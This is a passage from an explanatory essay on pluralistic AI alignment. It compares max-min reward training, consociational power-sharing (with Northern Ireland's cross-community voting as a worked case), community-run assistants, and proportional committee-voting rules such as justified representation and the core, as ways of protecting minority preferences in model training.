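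The method does not need group labels, but the developer has to choose the number of groups. It starts with one reward model per group and assigns each person to the group whose model gives their recorded choices the highest probability. If one model gives a person's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is 0.504, so the person joins that group over one whose model gives a product of 0.12. The method then refits each model to the people in its group and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. To train the assistant, it finds the group with the lowest average score, adjusts the assistant to raise that score, and checks again which group is lowest.

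Sorting people this way requires more than one comparison from each person. Halpern and colleagues explain that with only one each, a population in which nobody cares looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing views. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell the two populations apart.

Max-min can reduce the number of people who get the answer they want, as it does for the 100 people in blocs A and B. Suppose we ignore the penalty and score each bloc by the share of its members who get the answer they want. An assistant that always gives X satisfies 75 percent of A and 45 percent of B. Giving Y more often helps B and hurts A. Under max-min, the assistant gives each answer half the time, because that makes the lower of the two scores as high as possible, at 50 percent for both blocs. B gains 5 percentage points, A loses 25, and the number of satisfied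 people falls from 63 to an average of 50.

The result also depends heavily on where the boundary between blocs is drawn. If three people in A who want X swapped places with three in B who want Y, B would have 21 members who want X and 19 who want Y. Both blocs would then do best if the assistant always gave X. This swap would double how often the assistant gives X, with no change in what anyone wants.

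The groups' scores are also hard to compare. A reward model learns only from the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to every score would fit people's choices equally well. But adding 5 to A's scores and not B's could make B look like the worst-off group whatever the assistant did. The comparisons don't determine a common starting point for the scores, so a developer has to choose one, and the fairness of max-min results depends on that choice.

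Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by having it write film reviews. In the training data, 80 percent of the simulated people preferred positive reviews and 20 percent preferred short ones. Ordinary training produced long positive reviews, while max-min training produced short positive ones. Max-min training thus met the minority preference that ordinary training had neglected, but the two groups were easy to reconcile, since the majority did not care about length and the minority did not care about tone.

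The next experiment used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating people from two groups with different preferences. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single reward model predicted 72 percent of the majority's choices but only 42 percent of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, preferred the trained assistant's answers to the original model's. Group B is the minority in the ten-to-one data.

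| Pair of groups | Group | Max-min | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| First | B | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Second | A | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Second | B | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Third | A | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Third | B | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

Compared with the ten-to-one data, max-min training improved the minority's results by 10 to 15 points without lowering the majority's. Much of that improvement came from balance alone, since a single reward model trained on equal numbers from both groups already gave group B between 52 and 54 percent. Max-min gave group B another 8 points in the first pair and 2 or 3 in the others, but with only 50 test prompts, a difference of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance. The sorting method put every simulated person in the right group by its fourth round,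 but real people's values rarely fall into two such clear types.

Chakraborty and colleagues cite an egalitarian principle about the worst-off individual, but their method protects the worst-off group, and a group's average can hide members who do badly. Treating each person as a separate group would follow the principle more closely, but one person whom no answer satisfies could then determine how the assistant treats everyone else.

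Later work has tried to protect minorities without defining groups beforehand. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that ordinary training, with no penalty for departing from earlier behaviour, gives everything to the larger side even in a near tie. If 51 people out of 100 prefer one answer and 49 prefer another, the model always gives the first. They object that max-min and similar methods generally need to know who belongs to which group. Their alternative uses only pooled comparisons and ties each answer's probability to the share of people who like it best, so it is related to the proportional rules used in elections. It also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, though larger groups can gain more. Under max-min, a group of any size has a reason to look worse off than it is, because each step of training favours the group with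 the lowest score.

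## Power-sharing between blocs

Max-min training protects a small bloc only while the developer keeps using it. The bloc has no seat on the body that chooses the formula and cannot stop a change. Some divided countries have given their minorities both powers through what political scientists call consociationalism, in which recognised groups govern jointly, run some of their own affairs and can veto some laws. Several proposals for governing AI use parts of this model, though none uses all of it.

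### Lijphart's four devices

The Dutch political scientist Arend Lijphart developed the theory in the 1960s and 1970s. He started from the Netherlands, where Catholics, Protestants and secular citizens had long had their own schools, unions, newspapers and parties. Lijphart (1998), in *Consensus and Consensus Democracy*, finds the same four devices wherever leaders of a divided society have agreed to share power:

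- **Joint government.** Representatives of all the important groups sit in the government.
- **Proportional shares.** Groups get seats and public appointments in proportion to their size.
- **Mutual veto.** A minority can block decisions on the matters most vital to it.
- **Group autonomy.** Each group runs its own affairs as far as possible.

The devices depend on one another. Suppose the two blocs from the earlier example set up a ten-member council to write the rules for a shared assistant, with six seats for A and four for B. B is in the government and has its proportional share, but it loses six to four whenever the blocs disagree. A veto would let B block those decisions, but if B vetoed everything it disliked, the council would settle very little. Autonomy reduces this problem by letting each bloc decide as many questions as possible for its own members.

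Lijphart lists eleven countries that adopted power-sharing, from Canada in 1840 to South Africa in 1994, mostly at times of great tension or violence. Only the South Africans drew on an earlier example. The Colombians who made peace in 1958, for example, knew nothing of the Dutch settlement of 1917. The economist Arthur Lewis, who had advised West African governments, made much the same recommendations in 1965 after asking what kind of democracy would suit ethnically divided countries. Lijphart concludes that power-sharing is the rational choice for leaders facing civil strife. This explains well why leaders adopt power-sharing, but it is weaker evidence that power-sharing works. Power-sharing in Cyprus, which is on the list, broke down within about three years, and Czechoslovakia split in two in 1993.

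Lijphart thought the devices were more likely to work if no group had a majority, since a majority has little reason to share power, and if there were only a few groups of similar size. He thought it also helped if the country was small, its people felt some loyalty to the whole, and its leaders were used to compromise. He considered these conditions neither necessary nor sufficient, which makes the theory hard to refute. Its defenders can credit a success under bad conditions to skilful leaders and blame a failure on the conditions.

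The theory also assumes that each group has leaders who can make a bargain and persuade their followers to keep it. A church or a party may have such leaders, but a cluster that an algorithm finds in survey answers has none. A developer who appointed leaders for the cluster would be giving them authority that its members had never accepted.

### Groups named in law and groups formed by choice

Critics often object that power-sharing fixes people's identities. Lijphart and other defenders of the model, John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary, reply that this is true only of systems with predetermined groups, where the rules name the groups in advance and assign people to them. Self-determined groups gain their share only through people's own choices, such as votes or sign-ups.

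Cyprus's 1960 constitution is an example of the first kind. It divided citizens into a Greek and a Turkish community, and reserved the presidency for the Greek community and the vice-presidency for the Turkish one. Dutch school funding is an example of the second. Since 1917 the state has paid for private schools on the same terms as public ones, and the law does not list the religions that may run them. Muslims and Hindus, few of whom lived in the country in 1917, later opened schools under the same rule.

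Proportional elections also produce self-determined groups. If everyone in bloc B votes for B's party, that party wins four of the ten council seats. But the 18 members of B who want answer X can vote for a different party, and nobody has to decide whether they are still members of B.

This reply is convincing for seats, schools and budgets, which a rule can divide among whichever groups emerge, but it is less convincing for vetoes. A rule that needs no list of groups can require, say, more than 60 percent of the vote, which lets any 40 people in 100 block a proposal. But a group of ten could not block a proposal under that rule, and a rule that let ten people block one would give every other ten people the same veto. A designer who wants to protect a particular small group with a veto will therefore probably have to name it.

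### Barry's doubts about cause and effect

In 1975, Brian Barry questioned whether power-sharing had kept the peace in Lijphart's main examples. He argued that Switzerland had never been as deeply divided as Lijphart supposed, and that it settled major questions by majority vote in referendums. Austria's two main parties governed together from 1945 until 1966, then returned to ordinary competition without renewed conflict, so their coalition may not have been what kept the peace.

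Lijphart answered that successful power-sharing makes itself unnecessary, because groups that have cooperated for a generation no longer need its guarantees. That may well be true of Austria, but the same thing would have happened if the danger had been exaggerated all along, so the case is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

Comparisons of many countries do not settle the question either. Lijphart later studied a broader category, consensus democracies, which tend to have coalition governments and proportional elections. He found that they did about as well as majoritarian democracies at managing the economy and controlling violence. They did better at electing women and minorities, and more of their citizens voted. Lijphart attributed part of this to proportional elections, but acknowledged that both the institutions and their apparent benefits might come from a more community-minded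 culture. In *Conflict Management in Plural Societies*, Butenschøn (1985) concluded that the theoretical arguments against consociationalism are substantial.

Barry also worried about ethnic conflict. Churches and class-based parties are organisations, so their leaders can usually commit their members to a deal. But an ethnic group can act without any organisation, and a rival who denounces the deal can claim to speak for the group as plausibly as the person who signed it.

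### Horowitz on hardliners and shared votes

Donald Horowitz, an American scholar of ethnic conflict, centred his criticism of power-sharing on rivalry within each group. Where each group elects its own leaders, candidates compete for votes inside the group. A leader who compromises with the other side can lose those votes to a hardliner who promises not to. Guaranteeing each group a place in government removes one reason to moderate, since the hardliner no longer needs partners from the other side to get into office.

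Horowitz would instead make candidates depend on votes from outside their own group. One method is the alternative vote, in which people rank the candidates, and the candidate with the fewest votes drops out until somebody has a majority. Suppose a district of 100 voters has a hardliner and a moderate from one group and a single candidate from another:

| | First choices | After the last candidate drops out |
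|---|---|---|
| Hardliner, group A | 40 | 40 |
| Moderate, group A | 32 | 60 |
| Candidate of group B | 28 | Out |

The moderate wins with the second choices of group B's voters, and so has a reason to keep those voters satisfied. If voters could name only one candidate, the hardliner would have won.

But the result depends on how many first choices each candidate gets. If the moderate had 25 and group B's candidate had 35, the moderate would drop out first. Most of the moderate's votes would probably go to the hardliner, who would win with no help from group B. The method also does nothing in a district where nearly everyone belongs to one group. Supporters of power-sharing also object that it leaves a minority represented by moderates from the majority instead of by representatives of its own.

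Northern Ireland's experience partly supports Horowitz. Its voters did turn to the more radical party on each side, the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) and Sinn Féin. McCrudden, McGarry and colleagues (2016) report in *Why Northern Ireland's Institutions Need Stability* that these two parties had dominated the government since 2007. But both had become more moderate by the time they took office together. Sinn Féin had accepted the police, and the DUP had agreed to govern with Sinn Féin. O'Leary and others have argued that voters wanted tough negotiators who would still make a deal.

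### The Northern Ireland Assembly

The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 followed three decades of violence between unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want it to join the Republic of Ireland. McCrudden and colleagues, including McGarry and O'Leary, describe themselves as long-time advocates of the institutions. They point to a long decline in killings and the disarming of the main militias. Barry's question applies here too. The main ceasefires came before the agreement, and large-scale violence did not return when the Assembly stopped working from 2002 to 2007, from 2017 to 2020 and from 2022 to 2024. But the militias may have stopped fighting partly because they expected such a settlement.

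The system combines self-determined and predetermined groups. It allocates ministries by the d'Hondt method, which divides each party's seats by 1, 2, 3 and so on and gives the next ministry to the party with the highest remaining figure. If three parties had 42, 30 and 18 seats and there were six ministries, the six highest figures would be 42, 30, 21, 18, 15 and 14, so the parties would get three, two and one ministries respectively. A party earns its ministries by winning votes, whatever community its voters belong to.

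Votes on certain key decisions, such as the budget, work differently. Each member registers as unionist, nationalist or other, and a proposal needs cross-community support, which it can get in either of two ways:

| Test | All members voting | Unionists voting | Nationalists voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel consent | A majority | A majority | A majority |
| Weighted majority | 60 percent | 40 percent | 40 percent |

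The two tests can give different results. In the earlier example, 63 of the 100 people want X, including 75 percent of bloc A but only 45 percent of bloc B. X fails the first test, because it has no majority in B, but it passes the second. If a designer used only parallel consent, the 22 people in bloc B who don't want X could block it.

Members who register as other count towards the overall figure, but no separate figure depends on them. The votes of unionists and nationalists count twice. To see how much difference this makes, imagine an assembly of nine with three members of each kind, where everyone votes and is equally likely to vote either way, as Penrose assumed. Parallel consent then requires five votes in all, including two from unionists and two from nationalists. (The weighted majority adds nothing here, because it requires six votes and the same two from each side.)

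An "other" member's vote changes the result only if the yes votes among the remaining eight members come from exactly two unionists and two nationalists. This happens in 3 × 3, or nine, of the 256 possible patterns of the other eight members' votes. A unionist's vote changes the result in 61 of the 256 patterns, and in 58 of those it gives the proposal its unionist majority.

| Member | Chance of deciding a simple majority vote | Chance of deciding a cross-community vote |
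|---|---|---|
| Unionist or nationalist | 27 percent | 24 percent |
| Other | 27 percent | 4 percent |

Parties usually vote as blocs, which can make the difference greater. Schwartz's *How unfair is cross-community consent?* gives an example in which a unionist party, a nationalist party and a coalition of others have 36 seats each. Under simple majority voting, each of the three decides the outcome in half of the possible cases. Under the cross-community rules, a law passes if and only if both the unionists and the nationalists support it, so each of them still decides the outcome half the time, while the coalition of others never does. If the others had 56 of the 108 seats, they could pass any law alone under simple majority voting, but would decide only a quarter of cross-community votes.

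That study, published in 2010, nevertheless found that critics had overstated the unfairness to others. The rules mostly favoured the largest unionist party and the largest nationalist party over every smaller party. A small unionist party could lose more than the others, because its larger rival could usually secure or block a unionist majority without its votes.

Slugger O'Toole's *Has Northern Ireland's community veto problem been solved?* (2026) reports Schwartz's updated estimate, given at a Belfast seminar, that the rules now reduce the Alliance Party's voting power by about 41 percentage points. Alliance draws support from both communities and registers as "other". Its disadvantage has grown because it has become the third-largest party and the Assembly has shrunk. Sinn Féin used to gain from the rules but now loses, so only the DUP benefits. The calculation treats all coalitions of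 parties as equally likely, so it measures the fairness of the rules rather than each party's influence in practice.

Critics often suggest replacing the registers with a general threshold of 60 or 65 percent. The Assembly elected in 2022 had 37 unionists, 35 nationalists and 18 others. At 60 percent, a law would need 54 votes. Unionists and others had 55, so they could pass one without any nationalists, but nationalists and others had only 53 and would need at least one unionist. At 65 percent, neither combination would be enough. A general threshold treats every member equally, but the protection it gives each community changes with every election. If 35 nationalists, 30 unionists and 25 others won seats next time, nationalists and others could pass laws without any unionists even at 65 percent.

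Courts have left the matter to politicians. In 2024 the High Court in Belfast refused to hear a challenge from Raymond McCord, who wanted to stand for election without the label "other". According to Irish Legal News' *NI High Court*, the judge held that the state has wide discretion in seeking stable government in Northern Ireland's circumstances, and noted that the Assembly can review the rules itself.

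### Reforming the veto

The cross-community tests can apply to any law, not only to the listed key decisions, if enough members sign a "petition of concern". A petition could originally cover any subject and needed 30 signatures, which could all come from one party. The DUP held 38 seats from 2011 to 2017, so it could file one alone. In 2015 it used a petition to block a motion for same-sex marriage that had won a narrow majority, although the question had little to do with protecting unionists from nationalists.

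In the Northern Ireland Assembly briefing *Petitions of Concern*, Schwartz found that members had mostly used petitions against divisive motions, and that the procedure did not seem to have endangered the system of government. Schwartz also warned that too many vetoes can bring a political system down by preventing it from doing basic things.

Since 2022, the signatures have had to come from more than one party, and at least 30 members must confirm the petition after a 14-day wait. Schwartz expects this to widen the range of laws that can pass, because a veto is now harder to start. Disputes about vetoes have continued, and on 24 November 2026 members used a petition against a bill on the workforce for Irish-language schools.

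Schwartz would go further and require reasons. Petitions about flags, emblems, language or national identity would be presumed legitimate, but opponents could defeat one by showing that the law would do no appreciable harm to the petitioners' community. A fast-moving panel with some judicial role might decide such disputes. The Irish-language bill could test the idea, since Schwartz considers the claimed harm to unionists "strained". Other places already have similar limits. In Belgium the veto only delays a law, and in South Tyrol, a largely German-speaking province of Italy, representatives of a language group can challenge a law in court if two-thirds of them did not support it.

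A duty to give reasons would also help in an AI council. Bloc B could not block answer X just because 22 of its 40 members prefer Y. It would have to show that giving X as the default harms them.

The largest parties have another kind of veto, because either can bring down the government by leaving it. Sinn Féin did so in 2017 and the DUP in 2022. Emerson's *Sinn Féin’s plans for Stormont reform are historic. Naturally they’re being ignored* (2026) describes a Sinn Féin proposal under which a smaller party could replace a large one that refused to serve. The moderate nationalist SDLP has a similar plan. According to 4ni's *SDLP Unveils Three-Phase Plan To End Stormont Stalemate* (2026), it would offer an unfilled post of First Minister or deputy First Minister to the next eligible party, and later consider voluntary coalitions and less use of the community registers. These changes would keep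 groups in the system but weaken any one party's hold as their representative.

### Local authority over public algorithms

In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, the legal scholars Yiyang Mei and Michael Broyde draw on Althusius, the German thinker from whom Lijphart took the word "consociation". They argue that a program that distributes welfare or screens tenants exercises public power, so the people subject to it should authorise it through institutions that represent them. Tribal governments, municipalities and tenant councils could then approve such a system, attach conditions to it or refuse it within their own domains. States could also decline to run AI systems for the federal government.

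The argument is strongest for American Indian tribes, whose right to govern themselves does not come from the US Constitution. Mei and Broyde cite a Supreme Court case in which a tribe refused membership to the children of women who married outside it, though it accepted the children of men who did. The court let the rule stand. They conclude that a tribe alone should have authority over the programs it uses for enrolment, courts or benefits, even when outsiders find the effects controversial. They would extend that authority to non-members who use those systems.

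Tenant councils have a weaker claim. Federal regulations recognise resident councils as the "sole representative" of public-housing tenants, and housing providers must give reasonable consideration to tenant organisations' concerns. Mei and Broyde infer that councils should be able to contest or shape an AI system, and in some cases veto it. But a landlord can consider an objection and then reject it, so the duty to consider concerns does not give councils a veto. Mei and Broyde leave open how far the law allows a council to block a public program, and whether trade unions, school boards and churches should have similar powers.

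The proposal also gives individuals a right to resist systems that impose moral assumptions on them, and a credible threat of punishment would be enough to invoke it. This goes further than Lijphart's four devices, which all belong to groups. The right is the least developed part of the proposal, and it seems to conflict with the claim about tribes. If a tribe's own program penalised a member for her beliefs, she could refuse to submit to it only if the tribe's authority were not final.

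All of this concerns public authority rather than how models are trained. A tenant council might keep a screening program out of its buildings, but it would have no say in how a company trains the assistant those tenants use at home.

### Community-run assistants

Other proposals apply local control to AI systems more generally. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, reject the idea that people would agree on values if they reasoned well enough. They compare society to a patchwork of communities with different norms, held together by courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise. They think an AI system should follow the norms of the community it is working in.

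Their longer paper, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), uses online moderators as a model. Moderators of a technical support forum and a comedy forum allow different things, and an assistant should likewise adjust its output to the setting. This differs significantly from power-sharing because the unit is a setting, not a kind of person. Someone can be devout at church, blunt in a union meeting and silly on the comedy forum, and the assistant does not have to decide which of these the person really is.

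The norms of different settings still come into conflict. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. Two sets of norms apply to the transaction, so following local norms does not help until someone decides which set counts as local. Leibo and colleagues rely on existing institutions to make that decision and do not reserve seats or vetoes for communities.

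In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, proposes AI systems that each look after a single place or community. Tang models them on the *kami*, a spirit that in Japanese Shinto tradition may belong to one river or forest. Caps on resources, expiry dates and agreements not to expand would keep the systems small, and any wider role would need new democratic approval. The systems would follow common rules for dealing with one another, much as countries do under trade agreements. A higher-level system would step in only when a local one could not solve a problem.

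ROOST, an initiative that offers open tools for online safety, is a partial example. Platforms such as Bluesky and Discord can use these tools to train their own systems to detect images of child sexual abuse in their own cultural context and share what they learn, instead of depending on one company's detector.

Tang points out that people belong to many overlapping communities, so no single system would rule a whole person. This overlap protects well against the kind of register that Northern Ireland uses, but it makes the rule that the most local level should decide harder to apply. For example, a hospital nurse may belong to a religious community that objects to a treatment. Neither the hospital nor the religious community is more local, so the common rules would have to determine which system's advice applies on the ward.

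For decisions that affect everyone, Tang turns to individuals. When Taiwan wanted rules against fraudulent advertisements that used deepfakes, it sent text messages to 200,000 people and brought together 447 citizens, chosen to match the population, in online groups of about ten. Their proposals won more than 85 percent support across party lines, and amendments passed within months. The sample had proportional shares of different kinds of people, but nobody in it held a seat on behalf of a bloc. (Tang also favours scoring proposals by how well they appeal across groups.)

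In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) argue that current methods mostly reflect the preferences of a narrow group and concentrate control in institutions that are already powerful. They want developers to define the context in which a model will be used, allow for conflicting values, and involve the people affected. They also ask developers to report the background of the workers who label training data, which would at least show whose judgments a model had learned from. None of these measures guarantees any group a share of power, and Peter and Devlin say that their strategies cannot replace broader social change.

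| Proposal | Joint government | Proportional shares | Mutual veto | Group autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and Broyde | No, each community decides separately | No | Only within a community's own domain | Yes |
| Leibo and colleagues | Existing institutions, with no seats for blocs | No | No | Yes, according to the setting |
| Tang | Partly, through common rules | Only in samples of citizens | No general veto | Yes, within agreed limits |
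| Peter and Devlin | People take part, but blocs do not govern | No | No | Partly, since aims vary with the context |

All four proposals rely mainly on autonomy, the easiest of the devices to provide with software. But many of the communities' assistants would probably share an underlying model, and autonomy does not cover the choices the model's developer has to make for everyone. A community that objected to those choices could do little except look for another supplier.

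A council of communities could share control of that model, but it would need a rule for handling disagreements. Under a mutual veto, the existing version stays in place until every bloc accepts a change. This protects a minority that the existing version treats well. A minority that it treats badly is stuck with it, and having a veto doesn't help, because the minority needs enough votes from others to make a change.

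## Rules that let groups form from people's opinions

A rule that shares out several places can help a minority that a veto would not, without needing a list of groups. It counts every person once and entitles any large enough set of people who agree with one another to a share of the places. Voting theorists call such a set a cohesive group. A cohesive group has no membership list or leaders, and a person can belong to one on religion and a different one on taxes.

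### A minimum share for people who agree

Suppose the assistant can show the grieving user five replies instead of one. A language model has written many candidates, including versions of X, the reply that draws on faith, and of Y, the secular reply. Each of the 100 people marks the candidates they approve of. For simplicity, the 63 who want X approve every version of X and nothing else, and the 37 who want Y do the same for Y.

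If the five candidates with the most approvals win, all five will be versions of X, since each of those has 63 approvals. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) proposed a minimum standard that rules out this result. Suppose n people vote to fill k places. The winners provide justified representation if, in every group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same candidate, at least one person approves of a winner.

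Here n/k is 20, so the 37 people who want Y must get at least one version of it. Fifteen of them belong to bloc A and 22 to bloc B, but the rule does not depend on bloc membership. Membership would matter if each bloc filled its share of the places by majority vote. A would then fill three places with X, and B would fill two with Y. But the swap of members that changed the result of max-min training would give X a majority in B too, and X would take all five places. Justified representation would still require at least one version of Y after the swap, because the same 37 people would want it.

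The guarantee is to people, though, so Y itself doesn't have to win. If Y's supporters had also approved another reply, that reply could win instead and the standard would still be met.

Some set of winners always meets the standard, and a simple procedure finds one. It picks the candidate with the most supporters, sets those supporters aside, and repeats with the people who remain. After five rounds, there can't be 20 people left who all support the same candidate. That candidate would have had at least 20 supporters in every round, so each winner would have had at least 20 too, and the five rounds would have set aside all 100 people.

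Justified representation guarantees very little to a large group, since one place satisfies it whether the group has 20 members or 90. The extended version guarantees more places to larger groups. *Proportional Justified Representation* (2016) defines it this way: if at least ℓ × n/k people share at least ℓ approved candidates, at least one of those people must approve of ℓ or more winners. The 63 supporters of X are more than 3 × 20, so they are entitled to three places. The 37 supporters of Y are fewer than 40, so they are still entitled to only one. In this example, everyone in a group approves the same candidates, so a guarantee for one member covers them all. When approvals vary more, some members may do worse than others.

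That leaves the fifth place open. Proportional approval voting, which the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, scores each person's satisfaction as 1 for the first winner they approve of, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, then elects the set of winners with the highest total. A fourth version of X would add 63/4, or 15.75 points, and a second version of Y would add 37/2, or 18.5, so X gets three places and Y gets two. The d'Hondt method would split the places the same way between two parties of these sizes, but proportional approval voting doesn't require anyone to form a party.

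Aziz and colleagues proved that this rule always meets the extended standard. But finding the best set of winners can take far too long in a large election. A quicker version, which Sweden briefly used in the early 1900s, picks winners one at a time but can fail even the basic standard.

### The core

Both standards protect only people who approve the same candidates, while the core also protects people whose approvals partly overlap. A group is entitled to one place for every n/k members. A set of winners is in the core if no group can name a rival set, no larger than its entitlement, in which every member approves of more candidates than in the winning set.

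Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness*, give an example with six people, five candidates and three places. Suppose that candidates 1, 3 and 5 win:

| Person | Approves | Approved winners (1, 3, 5) | Approved in the rival set (2, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2, 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2, 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2, 5 | 1 | 2 |
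| 6 | 4, 5 | 1 | 1 |

Persons 2 to 5 all prefer the rival set. Because they make up four of the six people, they can claim two of the three places, so the winners are not in the core. The four have only one approved candidate in common, so extended justified representation would not entitle them to two places. If candidates 2, 4 and 5 win instead, no group has a complaint.

For years nobody knew whether every election has a set of winners in the core. Berker and colleagues called this a major open problem in December 2025, after showing by computer that the core always exists with up to seven candidates. In September 2026, Becker, Greger and Peters proved in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* that it exists with any number of candidates. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the voting rule and the proof in a long session with the researchers, who had hoped only for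 a good approximation. A formal version of the proof, checked in Lean, confirms the main theorem.

In the proof, each person has an imaginary budget of 1 to spend on winners they approve of. Nobody may pay more for any one winner than they leave unspent, and no winner may receive more than n/k in total. If the supporters of each losing candidate also have less than n/k left unspent in total, the winners are in the core.

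To see why, suppose a group prefers a rival set. Let each member pay the same as before for any winner that is also in the rival set, and an amount equal to their reserve for each new candidate they approve of. Each member approves of more candidates in the rival set than among the winners. So they can match every winner they lose with a new candidate, for whom they pay at least as much, and still have a new candidate left over to account for the reserve. Each member therefore pays at least 1 in total. But each new candidate collects less than n/k, and each of the others collects no more than n/k. The group therefore has fewer than n/k members for each place it wants, so it isn't entitled to those places.

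In the 100-person example, suppose everyone divides their budget equally between the winners they approve of and their reserve. If the supporters of another version of X or Y hold 20 or more in reserve, they have a valid claim to one more place.

| Places for X and Y | Reserve behind another X | Reserve behind another Y | In the core? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 10.5 | 37 | No |
| 4 and 1 | 12.6 | 18.5 | Yes |
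| 3 and 2 | 15.75 | 12.3 | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | 21 | 9.25 | No |

The theorem lets a developer make the same promise to every religion, party and opinion cluster, and to combinations of people nobody has thought of, without listing any of them. Becker and colleagues also provide a reasonably fast method for finding winners in the core. The promise does not determine a single outcome, since a four-to-one split and a three-to-two split both satisfy it. It also assumes several places to share. For cases with only one system, Berker and colleagues mention a suggestion by Vincent Conitzer and others that complaints of this kind could help developers decide when to build separate systems for different groups.

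### Proportional methods for training models

Developers usually have comparisons between two answers, often only a few from each person, rather than approval ballots. Several researchers have therefore looked for forms of proportionality that suit this kind of data.

To match each answer's probability to the share of people who like it best, the population-proportional alignment of Kim and colleagues has to estimate those shares from comparisons, which only put a ceiling on each. If 83 percent of people prefer Z to Y, for example, Y can be the favourite of at most 17 percent. The method finds the lowest ceiling for each answer and makes the probabilities proportional to these ceilings. For the earlier example with three replies, where Z offers sympathy and asks what would help, it gives these results:

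| Reply | People who like it best | Ceiling | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 51% | 51% | 43.6% |
| Z | 32% | 49% | 41.9% |
| Y | 17% | 17% | 14.5% |

Ordinary training with no penalty would always give Z, but here each reply gets at least 85 percent of its proportional share.

No method can do this exactly from comparisons alone, because different populations can produce the same comparisons. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them Y, X, Z and half ranked them Z, X, Y. Yet Y is the first choice of half the second population and of nobody in the first. Kim and colleagues prove that with M possible answers, no method can guarantee every answer more than 2/M of its proportional share, which is one fifth when there are ten answers.

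The method was tested on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Ordinary training chose films that beat a random one 78 percent of the time, but left the fans of at least one film with nothing. The proportional method beat a random film only 60 percent of the time, but even the worst-served film got 49 percent of its share. Results were weaker for a small language model trained on simulated people's favourite colours. The worst-served colour got only 9 percent of its share, compared with practically nothing under a standard training method. The guarantee also covers only people's first choices, not the rest of their rankings.

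In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models instead of one and give each a weight. The set is "pairwise calibrated" if, for every pair of answers, the combined weight of the models that score one answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it. For the 63–37 split between X and Y, one model with a weight of 0.63 that scores X higher and another with a weight of 0.37 that scores Y higher would be enough. A single model has to score one answer higher, which treats the split as 100–0, so its squared error on this pair is at least 0.37², or about 0.14.

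The method needs several people's judgments on each comparison to measure how they split, but not their identities. The researchers train one reward model on the splits, then add more, each trained to correct the errors that remain. The four datasets they used averaged 3.5 to 10 ratings per comparison, though AI models produced the ratings in one of them. On new prompts, two to four reward models matched the splits better than any single one could, and the gains became small after about six. The researchers also proved that the number of models required depends on the accuracy the developer wants, not on the size of the population.

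Nobody belongs to any of these reward models. A person may agree with one about religion and another about humour, so there are no group boundaries to dispute and no members for a leader to claim. But the models do not describe real groups either, since many different sets of models would fit the same data equally well. And when there are three or more answers, matching people's preferences between every pair does not ensure that the right share of models ranks each answer first.

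Complete rankings contain more information. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, published in October, ask how to condense many people's rankings into a few that represent them. They propose three standards, which would work as follows if a developer had to condense the 100 people's rankings of X, Y and Z into five:

| Standard | What each 20 people can secure in one of the five rankings | Example |
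|---|---|---|
| Positional | A candidate's place at or above a given rank | 51 people put X first, so at least two rankings must |
| Pairwise | One candidate's place above another | 37 people put Y above X, so at least one ranking must |
| Solid coalitions | The same set of candidates at the top, in any order | 63 people have X and Z as their top two, so at least three rankings must |

Three copies of the ranking X, Z, Y together with one of Z, X, Y and one of Z, Y, X meet all three standards. The positional and solid-coalition standards can each always be met, but the pairwise standard sometimes cannot. The counterexample for condensing four rankings into two needs 24 candidates, and a computer search found no failures with seven or fewer, so such failures may rarely matter in practice. All three standards can be met together when the candidates lie along a line and each person's liking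 for them falls off on either side of a favourite, as it does here with Z between X and Y. The work is purely theoretical, and turning the condensed rankings into usable reward models is still an open problem.

| Method | Data it needs | Group labels? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population-proportional alignment | Pooled comparisons | No | Covers first choices only, and only approximately |
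| Pairwise calibrated rewards | Several judgments on each comparison | No | Matches pairs, not choices among larger sets |
| Ranking compression | A complete ranking from each person | No | No tests on language models |

### Rules that reward agreement across groups

Proportional rules give people who disagree a share each. Other rules look for statements that people on different sides all accept, much as Horowitz wanted candidates to depend on votes from outside their own group. Polis, an online platform for large discussions, has a rule of this kind. Participants agree, disagree or pass on short statements, and they can add statements of their own. The software places participants on a two-dimensional map, where people who vote alike are close together, and a clustering algorithm sorts them into opinion groups. Each statement then gets a score for group-informed consensus, also called group-aware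 consensus:

consensus = the product, over all groups, of the share of the group that agrees

Suppose Polis finds one group of 80 people and another of 20:

| Statement | Group of 80 | Group of 20 | Everyone | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% agree | 20% agree | 76% agree | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 |
| Second | 70% agree | 70% agree | 70% agree | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 |

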